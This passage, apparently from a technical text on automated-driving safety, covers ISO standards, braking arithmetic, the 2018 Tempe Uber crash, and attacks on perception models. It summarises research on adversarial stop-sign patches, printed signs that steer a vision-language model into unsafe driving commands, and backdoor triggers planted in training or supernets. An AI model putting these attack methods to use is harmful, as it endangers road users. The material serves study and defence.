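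A hand-written rule can also discard a model's correct decision. Salay and colleagues suggest filtering out false detections with a partial specification, for example that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet (2.74 metres) tall. A street performer on one-metre stilts exceeds that limit. A person 1.85 metres tall also exceeds it if the software overestimates their distance by half, because it then calculates a height of almost 2.8 metres. In both cases the model correctly detects a pedestrian and a line of ordinary code discards the detection. The code does what its author intended, so the fault is in the assumption about height, which an engineer can find and change within minutes.

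Chen and colleagues describe a real check that failed in a more conventional way. The code handled signals from the vehicle's own perception and from an external message. When the perception data was too old, the program was supposed to delete it, but it deleted the external signals and kept the outdated data. The fix was to replace one variable name.

The last case is a vehicle that broadcasts a false position with a valid signature. The receiving car verifies the signature and brakes for a vehicle that isn't there. In the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, the sender's failure reaches the receiver as an external fault. An external fault can do harm only if the receiver has a vulnerability, meaning an internal fault that lets it in. Here the vulnerability is that the car acts on content it hasn't checked. The external fault is malicious if the sender is lying and accidental if its satellite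 positioning is broken, although the receiver may receive exactly the same bits either way. This can happen without a trained model, since the simulated vehicles of Gaber and colleagues adjusted their speed by hand-written rules. If the receiver uses a trained detector that accepts the message, the acceptance is a misclassification.

### Which standard applies

Carmakers use four standards to cover wrong decisions and software faults. One of them, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, including software bugs and hardware breakdowns. The current edition dates from December 2018, and work on a new version of its vocabulary began in October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN. ISO plans to open the vote on a draft of part 8 on 14 October 2026. The certification company UL wrote in a blog post, *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024),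 that it did not expect the new edition before 2027, and listed artificial intelligence among the topics the edition needs to cover.

That suggests the 2018 edition did not close a gap that Salay and colleagues had found in the 2011 edition. They reviewed the 75 software techniques in part 6 of the standard, 34 of which apply to individual components. About 40% of these 34 made no sense for a trained model. For instance, a ban on using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a neural network. Others carried over directly, including fault injection, where testers deliberately damage a component, in this case by breaking links in the network or changing its weights. Salay and colleagues proposed that the standard state the intent of each technique, so that developers could meet it by other means. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) then adapted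 the requirements of part 6 one by one and added new ones to fill gaps.

Salay and colleagues recommended against using a single network to steer directly from camera images, because an assessor then has no separate components to examine. Some carmakers' driver assistance systems now steer this way.

Salay and colleagues also wanted the definition of a hazard to include harm without any malfunction, such as harm from a driver who trusts the automation too much and stops paying attention. ISO 21448, a standard on the safety of the intended functionality, now covers such harm. It addresses risk from functional insufficiencies, which are limits in a system's specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing has broken (ISO, 2022). The definition isn't restricted to trained models, so an incomplete requirement for conventional software can also fall under it. The standard excludes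 cybersecurity threats and functions, such as airbags, for which engineers already have well-established tests. The 2022 edition is current but under review.

ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers attacks. It sets out how manufacturers should manage cybersecurity risks from the first concept until a vehicle is scrapped. The newest of the four is ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. It covers both conventional faults in a component that uses AI and outputs that are not good enough, so it overlaps with both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The assignments below follow from these scopes, and engineers could dispute some of them.

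| Case | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | ISO/SAE 21434 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled training image | Possibly, as a development mistake | Yes, if the model performs poorly as a result | Only if someone mislabelled it on purpose | Yes |
| Object never seen in training | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hand-written rule discards a correct detection | Yes, if the code departs from its requirement (wrong variable) | Yes, if the requirement is inadequate (height limit) | No | Only if the rule is part of the AI component |
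| Correctly signed false message | Yes, if the sender's equipment is broken | Possibly, if the receiver can't cope with honest mistakes | Yes, if the sender is lying | Only if a trained model accepts the message |

The two hand-written checks fall under different standards, although each is a line or two of ordinary code. An engineer who has only a recording of the braking may not know whether the message was deliberately false or caused by a defect, and so may not know which of the company's teams should deal with it.

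A sticker on a stop sign is harder to assign to a standard. ISO 21448 covers a sign that a camera can't read because of snow, but it excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks on a vehicle's electronic systems and their interfaces, but the person who puts up the sticker doesn't touch the car. Whether the camera's view counts as an interface is open to interpretation.

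## How a misclassification becomes a crash, or does not

An engineer can learn little about the danger of a misclassification from the label alone. A car whose perception model labels a cyclist as a pedestrian will probably still brake, because its planner avoids both. If the model labels the cyclist as background, the car may drive on. Even then, nobody gets hurt if the cyclist is still 200 metres away and the model labels the next image correctly, or if a driver is watching and brakes in time.

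Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales. *Severity* runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal). *Exposure* describes how often a vehicle is in a situation where the failure would matter, from E0 (hardly ever) to E4 (more than about a tenth of driving time). *Controllability* describes whether the people involved can still prevent the harm, from C0 to C3. At C3, fewer than nine in ten drivers could prevent it. Together the ratings give a level from A to D, and D requires the most thorough development.

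An engineer might rate a missed cyclist in city traffic at 50 km/h as S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and, with nobody at the wheel, C3 for controllability, which gives level D. At walking pace in a car park, the same miss might be S1, E4 and C2, which gives level A. The exposure rating reflects how often the situation occurs, not how often the component fails in it. Leaving out the failure rate makes sense for a bug that developers can remove, but a trained model will keep making some errors, so its developers also need to know its error rate in those situations.

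Controllability depends on warning as well as skill, because a driver who gets no warning has less time to correct the system's mistake. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes a suspected defect in Tesla's FSD driver assistance, which is in an estimated 2.4 million cars. The system may fail to detect when poor visibility has degraded it and may not warn the driver appropriately.

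### What one second costs

A car travelling at speed $v$ and braking at a constant rate $a$ stops within $v^2/2a$. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and 7 m/s², that is 13.8 metres. If the perception model takes one second longer to recognise an obstacle, the car covers another 13.9 metres before it slows, so the total distance doubles. For an obstacle at distance $d$ and a delay $t$, the impact speed is

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a\,(d - vt)}$$

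If the obstacle is 20 metres away, a car that brakes at once stops with 6 metres to spare. A car that brakes one second late has only 6.1 metres left for braking and hits the obstacle at about 37 km/h. The result changes a lot with speed:

| Speed | Braking at once, obstacle 20 m away | Braking one second late |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | Stops after 5 m | Stops after 13 m |
| 50 km/h | Stops after 14 m | Hits it at 37 km/h |
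| 70 km/h | Hits it at 36 km/h | Hits it at 69 km/h |

The distance to the obstacle matters just as much. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes one second late still stops in time for anything more than 27.7 metres away, and even a car that brakes promptly hits anything closer than 13.8 metres. The delay determines whether there is a crash only between these two distances, though at shorter distances it still makes the impact harder.

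Suppose the model processes ten images a second and the obstacle is 20 metres away. If the model misses the obstacle in four consecutive images, the car can still stop. After five misses, the car hits it at about 11 km/h, and after ten, at 37 km/h. An accuracy score that counts each image separately gives the fifth miss the same weight as the first.

### When to brake on a suspicion

When a car misses an object, it keeps driving towards it, whereas a false alarm makes the car react to something that isn't there or isn't in the way. No detection threshold avoids both errors, so engineers have to decide how many false alarms to accept for each miss they avoid.

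Let $p$ be the probability that an obstacle is in the car's path, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of failing to brake for a real one and $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of braking for nothing. Driving on has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, and braking has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$. Braking is the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

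If a missed obstacle does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever the probability of an obstacle exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. It should therefore brake even when the road is 99.8% likely to be clear.

Suppose the car passes 300 shadows, bags and signposts in an hour, and the model correctly gives each a 0.2% chance of being a person in its path. Under the rule, the car brakes 300 times, or every 12 seconds, and on average fewer than one stop is for a person. Braking is still the better choice under the rule. If a needless stop counts as one unit of harm, braking causes about 300 units and driving on would cause an average of 600.

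But the harm from a needless stop depends on the traffic behind. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes equally hard needs a gap of 13.9 metres, so one following at 10 metres will hit the car. If that makes a false alarm 50 times as harmful, the threshold rises to 50/1,050, or 4.8%. The formula also requires a true probability, and a confidence score may not be one.

Engineers can make the choice less stark by letting the planner ease off the accelerator or wait for another image. At 50 km/h, the car travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. Waiting that long hardly matters at a distance of 100 metres, but at 14 metres it uses up the last chance to stop. The 0.1% threshold makes most sense when waiting any longer would leave too little room to stop.

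### Official investigations of needless braking

NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) closed an investigation of Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. NHTSA examined 7,632 hard-braking events and found that Cruise vehicles had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. The events included all braking above certain thresholds, such as a rate of deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate, so the figures don't show how often a needless stop ends in a crash.

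Cruise recalled the software in all 1,194 of its vehicles. According to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), a car could brake unexpectedly if it mispredicted the path of someone close behind, or if its sensors became less precise at such short range. The car could then brake because of a cyclist behind it, endangering that cyclist. It could also brake for a supposed risk ahead.

Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and filed the recall to settle the matter. It identified eight possibly related collisions and argued that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do, but the ten crashes happened whether or not that is true.

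NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) found that vehicles from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had contributed to four collisions, all involving vulnerable road users, with injuries in three. In March 2025 Zoox recalled its software because it could react "over-cautiously" and brake too hard. Shepardson (2025) reports that two months later Zoox also recalled 270 vehicles because their software could mispredict what a car slowly approaching from the side would do, which might leave the robotaxi unable to avoid a crash.

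Most unexpected braking probably harms no one. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists about 25,900 incidents among 695,000 Teslas, with no crashes or injuries. The investigation began with 354 complaints, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022). A Tesla driver can override the braking with the accelerator, which may help explain the lack of reported harm, and much also depends on the driver behind. For certain Hondas, by contrast, NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) lists 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related to unwanted emergency braking. These are allegations, and unwanted braking can have causes other than a trained model's error.

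### One wrong image and one wrong manoeuvre

An image-level error is a wrong result for a single camera image, radar echo or laser scan. A vehicle-level error is a wrong movement, such as driving towards a cyclist or stopping in an empty lane. Several parts of the car can keep an image-level error from causing a vehicle-level error.

If the detector misses a cyclist in one image, the tracking code can keep the cyclist on its list and estimate their position from their last speed. If a detector missed the cyclist in 10% of images at random, it would miss five in a row only once in 100,000 sequences of five. Real misses are rarely that random, because a rain cape that causes a miss in one image will probably cause another in the next. Tracking therefore helps much more with a brief miss than with repeated misses caused by a gap in the training data.

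Trackers also filter out false alarms, for instance by requiring three detections before they report an object. At ten images a second, the third detection comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres in that time. Requiring more detections makes the car brake less often for shadows, but it also delays braking for people.

A second sensor leads to the same trade-off. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1% of real obstacles and each raise a false alarm in 1% of harmless scenes, independently of each other. If either sensor can trigger braking alone, misses fall to 0.01% but false alarms rise to about 2%. If both must agree, false alarms fall to 0.01% but misses rise to about 2%. If heavy rain affects both sensors at once, their errors are no longer independent, and a car that brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle will miss more than 0.01% of obstacles.

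Mistaking a parked van for a parked lorry doesn't affect the planned route, as long as the model gets the position and size right. However, the planner uses some labels to predict what an object will do next, and an error in one of these can change the route. Zoox listed mislabelled double-parked vehicles among the causes of needless lane crossings in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). In some of these crossings, the robotaxi could stop in front of oncoming traffic, but no such stop had led to a collision by the time of the recall.

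### Tempe, 18 March 2018

A test vehicle from Uber's automated-driving division killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its software had repeatedly changed its classification of her. The main account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

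The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 71 km/h shortly before ten at night, with one employee in the driver's seat. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. Braking at 7 m/s², the car could have stopped within about 28 metres.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
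|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

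Whenever the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It then predicted her path partly from the label. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane, and it treated "other" objects as stationary. It never used her movement across the road to predict that she would keep crossing.

The changes in label mattered more than the exact label. A car should avoid vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians alike, so any of the three labels could have been good enough if the software had tracked her sideways movement. Keeping one label would not have been enough by itself, because the software predicted that a "vehicle" would follow its lane.

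The software planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. Avoiding her now required braking harder than 7 m/s², which Uber had defined as an emergency. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it worried that false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres.

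When the second ended, the car was programmed to use the permitted braking only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, without braking hard just to reduce the impact. The Volvo hit her at 63 km/h. It could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road.

Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 m/s² per second. About 22 metres remained before impact when the one-second delay began. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking immediately under this limit would have reduced the impact speed to perhaps 50 or 55 km/h. Under the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been below 40 km/h. The delay was therefore only part of the problem with the emergency design.

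The operator could have prevented the crash. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond. The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she had looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. In ISO 26262 terms, the event was controllable for an attentive driver, but Uber had no good reason to assume that she would be attentive. The NTSB notes that people monitor automation poorly, and that the more reliable it is, the more likely they are to miss its failures.

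### What the model got wrong and what people chose

The perception software never labelled the woman as a pedestrian. It is hard to tell how much of this failure came from the trained model, because the NTSB report gives two explanations. According to one passage, the system never classified her correctly because she was away from a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. According to another, the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.

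Uber's engineers chose the rest of the system's behavior. They had it discard an object's history whenever the object's label changed. They did not design it to account for jaywalkers, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them. They also wrote the rules that delayed braking and prevented hard braking when it could only soften an impact. All of this code could have passed every test and run exactly as designed.

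The engineers also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module couldn't rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo rated the system's pedestrian detection only up to 69 km/h, slightly below the car's speed that night. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the scene on a closed course with a real XC90 and a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

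Managers had removed a second employee from the test cars about five months earlier. They rarely reviewed the video from the cameras that faced the operators, even though earlier checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules. The division had no dedicated safety manager. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing factors.

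After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake without the one-second delay. It then replayed the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said this version recognised the pedestrian at about 88 metres and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber ran this test itself. The new version also included other changes, so the result doesn't show how much keeping the history contributed. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h).

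### Scoring errors by their effect on the plan

A standard accuracy score counts a missed cyclist ahead and a missed parked car behind as one error each. The simplest remedy is to weight each miss by whether the object is near the planned path and within stopping distance. Another remedy is to run the planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measure how much the plan changes.

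Jonah Philion, Amlan Kar and Sanja Fidler proposed a measure of the second kind in 2020. They trained a planner on recordings of human driving, so that it gives a probability for each position the car might take next. If $P(x)$ is the probability of option $x$ with the true objects and $Q(x)$ the probability with the detected ones, the difference is

$$D = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

A simplified planner that can only brake or continue might give braking a probability of 0.9 when the cyclist is on the list and 0.1 when the cyclist is not. Missing the cyclist then scores 1.76. If missing a parked car changes the probability of braking only from 0.10 to 0.09, that error scores about 0.0006. Each error is one missed object, but the first scores roughly 3,000 times as high as the second.

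The score can understate a mistake if the planner makes bad assumptions. A planner that expects nobody to cross away from a crosswalk may produce much the same plan whether or not the model labels a pedestrian there correctly, so the mistake would be scored as minor. The score also compares plans at a single moment, without following what happens as the car keeps moving. In Tempe, an engineer who scored each moment separately with Uber's planner might have found little wrong until the last second and a half, because until then the software had placed the woman outside the car's path.

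## Errors caused on purpose

Uber's software lost track of the woman in Tempe by accident. Engineers describe accidental errors with averages, such as misses per thousand cyclists, because nothing makes those errors more likely at the moments when they would do the most harm. An attacker can cause errors at those moments. A model that misses one cyclist in a thousand may be tolerable in ordinary traffic, but an attacker who learns what the missed case looks like can recreate it repeatedly.

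### Averages and worst cases

The error rate that developers measure is an average over many inputs. If $f$ is the model, $x$ an input and $y$ its correct category, the error rate is the probability

$$\Pr\big[f(x) \neq y\big]$$

Suppose an attacker can add a change $\delta$ to each input, as long as its size $\|\delta\|$ stays within a limit $\varepsilon$. Now an input counts as an error if any permitted change makes the model fail:

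$$\Pr\big[f(x+\delta) \neq y \ \text{ for some } \ \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\big]$$

The first number can be 0.1% while the second is 100%. This happens if the model gets 999 images in 1,000 right, but each of them has a close neighbour that it gets wrong. Such a neighbour is an adversarial example. With $t$ for the category the attacker wants, the usual search for the smallest change becomes

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) = t$$

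Ordinary software also needs worst-case reasoning, because a program that mishandles only one file in a billion is reliable for its users but still insecure if an attacker can write that file. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, a 2022 paper, compares weaknesses in models to software vulnerabilities, many of which come from human error rather than sabotage. It hypothesizes that normally trained models also contain weaknesses that an attacker could exploit without having tampered with the training. The comparison is weaker for repair, because a programmer who finds the mishandled file can usually correct the code that reads it, whereas a developer who finds one adversarial example has learned little about where the others are.

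### Ten thousand small changes

A simple model shows how the two error rates can differ so much. It computes a score for "cyclist" from a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels by multiplying each of the 10,000 brightness values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight and adding up the results. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker may shift each pixel by 0.01, which is two or three of the usual 256 brightness levels and hard to see.

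To lower the score, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. All the shifts then push the score in the same direction, and it falls by

$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1.0$$

If the shifts are random, about half push the score up and half push it down, so they mostly cancel. The typical change grows only with the square root of the number of pixels:

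$$\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.01$$

At the junction with the lorry, the classifier's raw scores were 2.0 for cyclist, 1.0 for pedestrian and 0.5 for background, which gave a confidence of 0.63 for cyclist. If an attacker lowers the cyclist score by 1.0, the confidence falls to 0.38 and the cyclist drops off the object list at a threshold of 0.5. Random noise of the same strength typically changes the score by only 0.01, which leaves the confidence at 0.63. A tester who tried a million noisy copies of the image would almost certainly never see the failure, because the score has to fall by about 0.53, more than fifty times the typical change. The attacker's change is a hundred times the typical one, and it would be a thousand times with a million pixels and the same sizes of weight and shift.

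In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many trained networks, though not simple sums like this one, behave almost like sums when their inputs change very slightly, which would explain why tiny alterations can have such large effects. That may be only part of the explanation. Whatever the cause, a low measured error rate does not limit how high the error rate can be under attack.

The attacker in this example knows every weight and controls every pixel. On a road, people can change the scene in front of the camera, but they can't normally set the pixels of the image it records.

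### Altered stop signs

In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues applied the idea to real objects instead of image files. They had full knowledge of the model they were attacking and designed printed stop-sign patches to work from many distances and angles. They filmed the signs, partly from a moving car, and ran the recordings through the model, so the tests did not involve a car driving itself.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, give the attack's original outdoor success rate as about 63.5% between 0 and 30 feet, and got 61.0% when they reproduced it. The effect is therefore real, but 30 feet is only 9 metres, and a car at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop even with hard braking. A car that first stopped detecting the sign at 9 metres should already have been braking for some time.

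### Words that a model treats as orders

Some newer driving research uses vision-language models, which take camera images and written instructions and answer in text, such as a command to stop. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether printed words in the scene can change that command. They picked scenes with a clear safe answer, such as waiting while pedestrians cross. A plain sign telling the car to go did not always work, so they used a program to find signs that worked across several images, then tested those signs on images the search had not used.

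The attacker in this study never touches the car or hacks its computers, but needs to send test queries to the same model beforehand and to know the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Burbano and colleagues consider this realistic because product documents or leaks often reveal such prompts.

On the unseen driving images, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen command in 82% of cases with the sign and in 2% without it. InternVL, a smaller model that anyone can download, did so in 51% of cases with the sign and in 33% without it. Because InternVL often gave this dangerous command without the sign, the sign accounts for only part of its failures.

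The researchers then printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robotic vehicle. Another robot blocked its path, so the right command was to stop. GPT-4o told the vehicle to proceed 88% of the time when the sign was on the other robot, 93% when the sign stood to one side, and 4% when there was no sign. These figures are rates of commands issued in response to photographs, not collision rates, and the team did not test a road car. Both models are general-purpose and old by the standards of late 2026. In a separate simulation, where each decision affected what happened next, a sign diverted a drone to an unsafe roof in 92% of landings.

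In one case, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned the robot ahead and the risk of a collision, then gave the sign as a reason to move forward. The model made the wrong decision despite identifying the objects and words correctly. A similar problem occurs in databases when an attacker types a command into a form field meant for a name. Programmers prevent this by keeping data separate from commands, but nobody has found an equally reliable way to do so with language models. A car can't ignore all text, because it has to obey signs held up by road workers. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the vehicle has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its situation, which is a sensible aim but leaves the decision with a trained model.

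### Triggers hidden during training

An attacker with access to the training process can use poisoning to add a *backdoor*, a hidden reaction to a particular trigger, instead of searching for a model's existing weaknesses. *BadNets* (2017) demonstrated this with traffic signs and a trigger about the size of a sticky note. The model behaves normally when the trigger is absent, so it can get a perfect score on held-back test images.

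A carmaker may receive a deliberately compromised model from a supplier. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) describes a supplier who has full access to a vision-language model and makes it recommend accelerating whenever a football is in the street, even though children may well be playing nearby.

Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025), in *VillainNet*, hid a trigger in a *supernet*, a large network that contains many smaller ones with shared parameters. A device can switch between the smaller networks while it runs, so a car might use a slow but accurate one when driving slowly in a storm and a faster one in sunshine. Ordinary poisoning spreads the trigger to nearly all the smaller networks, so a defender can discover it by testing any one of them. The researchers confined the trigger to one smaller network of their choice, out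 of as many as $10^{19}$.

On a collection of German traffic signs, the chosen network gave the attacker's label for 75.0% to 99.6% of the images with the trigger, depending on which network the researchers chose. The rate for other networks they checked mostly stayed below 7%, and accuracy on normal images stayed around 95%. They calculate that a defender would have to test 66 networks on average to find an affected one, though fewer than 30 were enough in half of their twelve settings and the hardest took 250. This calculation assumes that the defender's test recognises an affected network.

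This attacker needs far more access than someone using a printed sign. Oygenblik and colleagues consider a malicious insider, malware on the training servers, and a poisoned supernet that other companies download. The attacker must also find out how the car chooses between networks. The experiments used image classifiers but no vehicle, so the car in the storm is only an illustration.

*Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024) includes a test on a beta version of a commercial automated vehicle, using a trigger the size of an A4 sheet. The attack worked in all but two cases, and the paper attributes those failures to distance and viewing angle. It doesn't name the company behind the driving system because of a confidentiality agreement, which makes the result hard for others to check.

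Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that evaluations of poisoning aimed at specific inputs usually report the average success rate over randomly chosen targets. This average may understate the danger from an attacker who can choose an easy target and overstate it when the attacker wants one particular car to miss one particular sign.

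### Would the car still stop?

Jiajun Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that there was little need to worry about automated vehicles, because a moving car sees a sign from many distances and angles, and an alteration that fools a detector in one image often fails in the next. Patches designed for many viewpoints, like those of Eykholt and colleagues, partly answer this argument. But it still raises the right question of whether the detector's errors last long enough to change what the car does.

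Wang and colleagues tested five combinations of a published stop-sign attack and a detector. They filmed altered signs along a real road from 45 metres down to 4 metres and measured how often each detector found the sign at each distance. They then simulated a car that detected the sign at those rates. The car had a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot. It made ten runs at each of three speeds: 25, 30 and 35 mph.

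The simulated car did not run any stop signs, although the attacks hid the sign from the detectors in up to 71.2% of cases. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to brake. In the last five metres before it must start braking, one of the detectors still found the altered sign in 90.4% of images. The car covers those five metres in about 0.37 seconds, enough for three or four images at ten a second. If each image has a 9.6% chance of a miss, independently of the others, the chance of three misses in a row is less than one in a thousand.

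The attack also had less effect than the 71.2% suggests. That figure is an average over nine distance ranges, and at most of them the detector, an old one called YOLO v2, couldn't find an unaltered sign either. Based on the detection rates Wang and colleagues report, it missed the unaltered sign 66.4% of the time, averaged over the same ranges, so the attack added only about five percentage points.

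However, the simulation may make the car look safer than it is, because it dropped each detection at random, while real misses tend to come several in a row. Thirty runs per combination are also too few to rule out a violation rate of several per cent. More importantly, the attacks were designed to fool a detector, without considering where a car has to brake. When Wang and colleagues redesigned them with braking distance in mind, the violation rate rose by around 70%, presumably percentage points, since it started at zero. The first result therefore applies to the attacks published up to then and is weak evidence of how safe the car was.

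Justin Gilmer and colleagues raised a different objection in 2018. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, and has no reason to keep the change small. Wind also knocks signs over, so a car that crashes whenever a sign is missing is unsafe even without attackers. Activists in San Francisco gave this objection some support in 2023, when they immobilised robotaxis without adversarial examples by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

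Small changes can still matter to an attacker who wants to avoid notice. Human drivers will see and report a sign lying on the ground, but a slightly marked sign that misleads only machines may stay up for weeks. An attacker may also want to harm only automated cars. Gilmer and colleagues are probably right, though, that there are easier ways to simply cause a crash at a junction.

### Four cars on a rooftop

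Researchers can't inspect the models inside most commercial cars, so they design an attack on a public model and hope it also works on the car's model. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled the sign recognition in a commercial car, but a result from one car doesn't show how common such weaknesses are.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They printed patches meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs, based on three published attacks and two public models. Not every car recognises both signs, so this made 30 combinations. They drove towards the sign three times for each combination and checked whether the sign appeared on the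 car's display.

The attacks succeeded on every attempt in two of the 30 combinations, both with a stop sign and the same car, and failed on every attempt in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

The researchers think that memory may be a major reason. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one second, removed it, waited a minute and drove on. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present until they had passed its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. A fake sign has to work only once. If there are ten such moments and each is independent of the others, the chances are as follows:

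| Success at each moment | Real sign stays hidden | Fake sign gets accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Practically never | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | Practically always |
| 99% | 90% | Practically always |

Successive images of the same sign are not really independent, but memory clearly makes hiding attacks less likely to succeed. Taking memory into account, Wang and colleagues find that the success rate of some published hiding attacks drops from 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker has full knowledge of the model.

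Cars' memory of stop signs can't fully explain why attacks failed on the rooftop. The one car without this memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that two attacks fooled does have it. The tests also covered only attacks that hide signs, although the researchers' analysis suggests that attacks that use fake signs are easier.

The test conditions probably helped the cars as well. They drove at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure in bright sunshine, starting about 50 metres from the sign. At that speed the approach takes 22 seconds, instead of less than four at 30 mph, so the camera had about six times as many chances to detect the sign. Each combination was also tried only three times, and an attack that works half the time would fail all three attempts in one case out of eight.

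The 6.67% figure is an average, but an attacker who can choose the target cares about the stop sign that one popular car missed six times out of six. Carmakers sell many thousands of cars of the same model, so an attacker with a printer doesn't need an attack that works on every brand.

### Training on the attacks

The best-known defence, adversarial training, puts altered images into the training itself. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the average loss $L$ on the training images. Adversarial training reduces the average of the worst losses that an attacker could cause within a limit $\varepsilon$:

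$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

For each image $x_i$, the program searches for the permitted change that raises the loss the most. It then adjusts the parameters so that the model gives the correct category $y_i$ for the altered image. If the search takes ten steps, each round of training needs roughly eleven times the computation. The model usually also loses some accuracy on unaltered images, so a carmaker may have to accept more accidental errors to reduce those caused by attackers.

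Adversarial training makes many known attacks less effective, but it does not prove that a model is secure. The search for harmful input changes during training can miss the worst one, and an attacker with a better search may find it later. Developers can show that a model withstands the attacks they tried, much as testers can show that a program handles the files they tried.

### A guaranteed radius

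Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee. Instead of classifying an image once, the software makes many copies, adds random noise to each and takes the category that wins most often. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the model assigns a noisy copy to the winning category, and $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up. The result then cannot change as long as the attacker's alteration is smaller than

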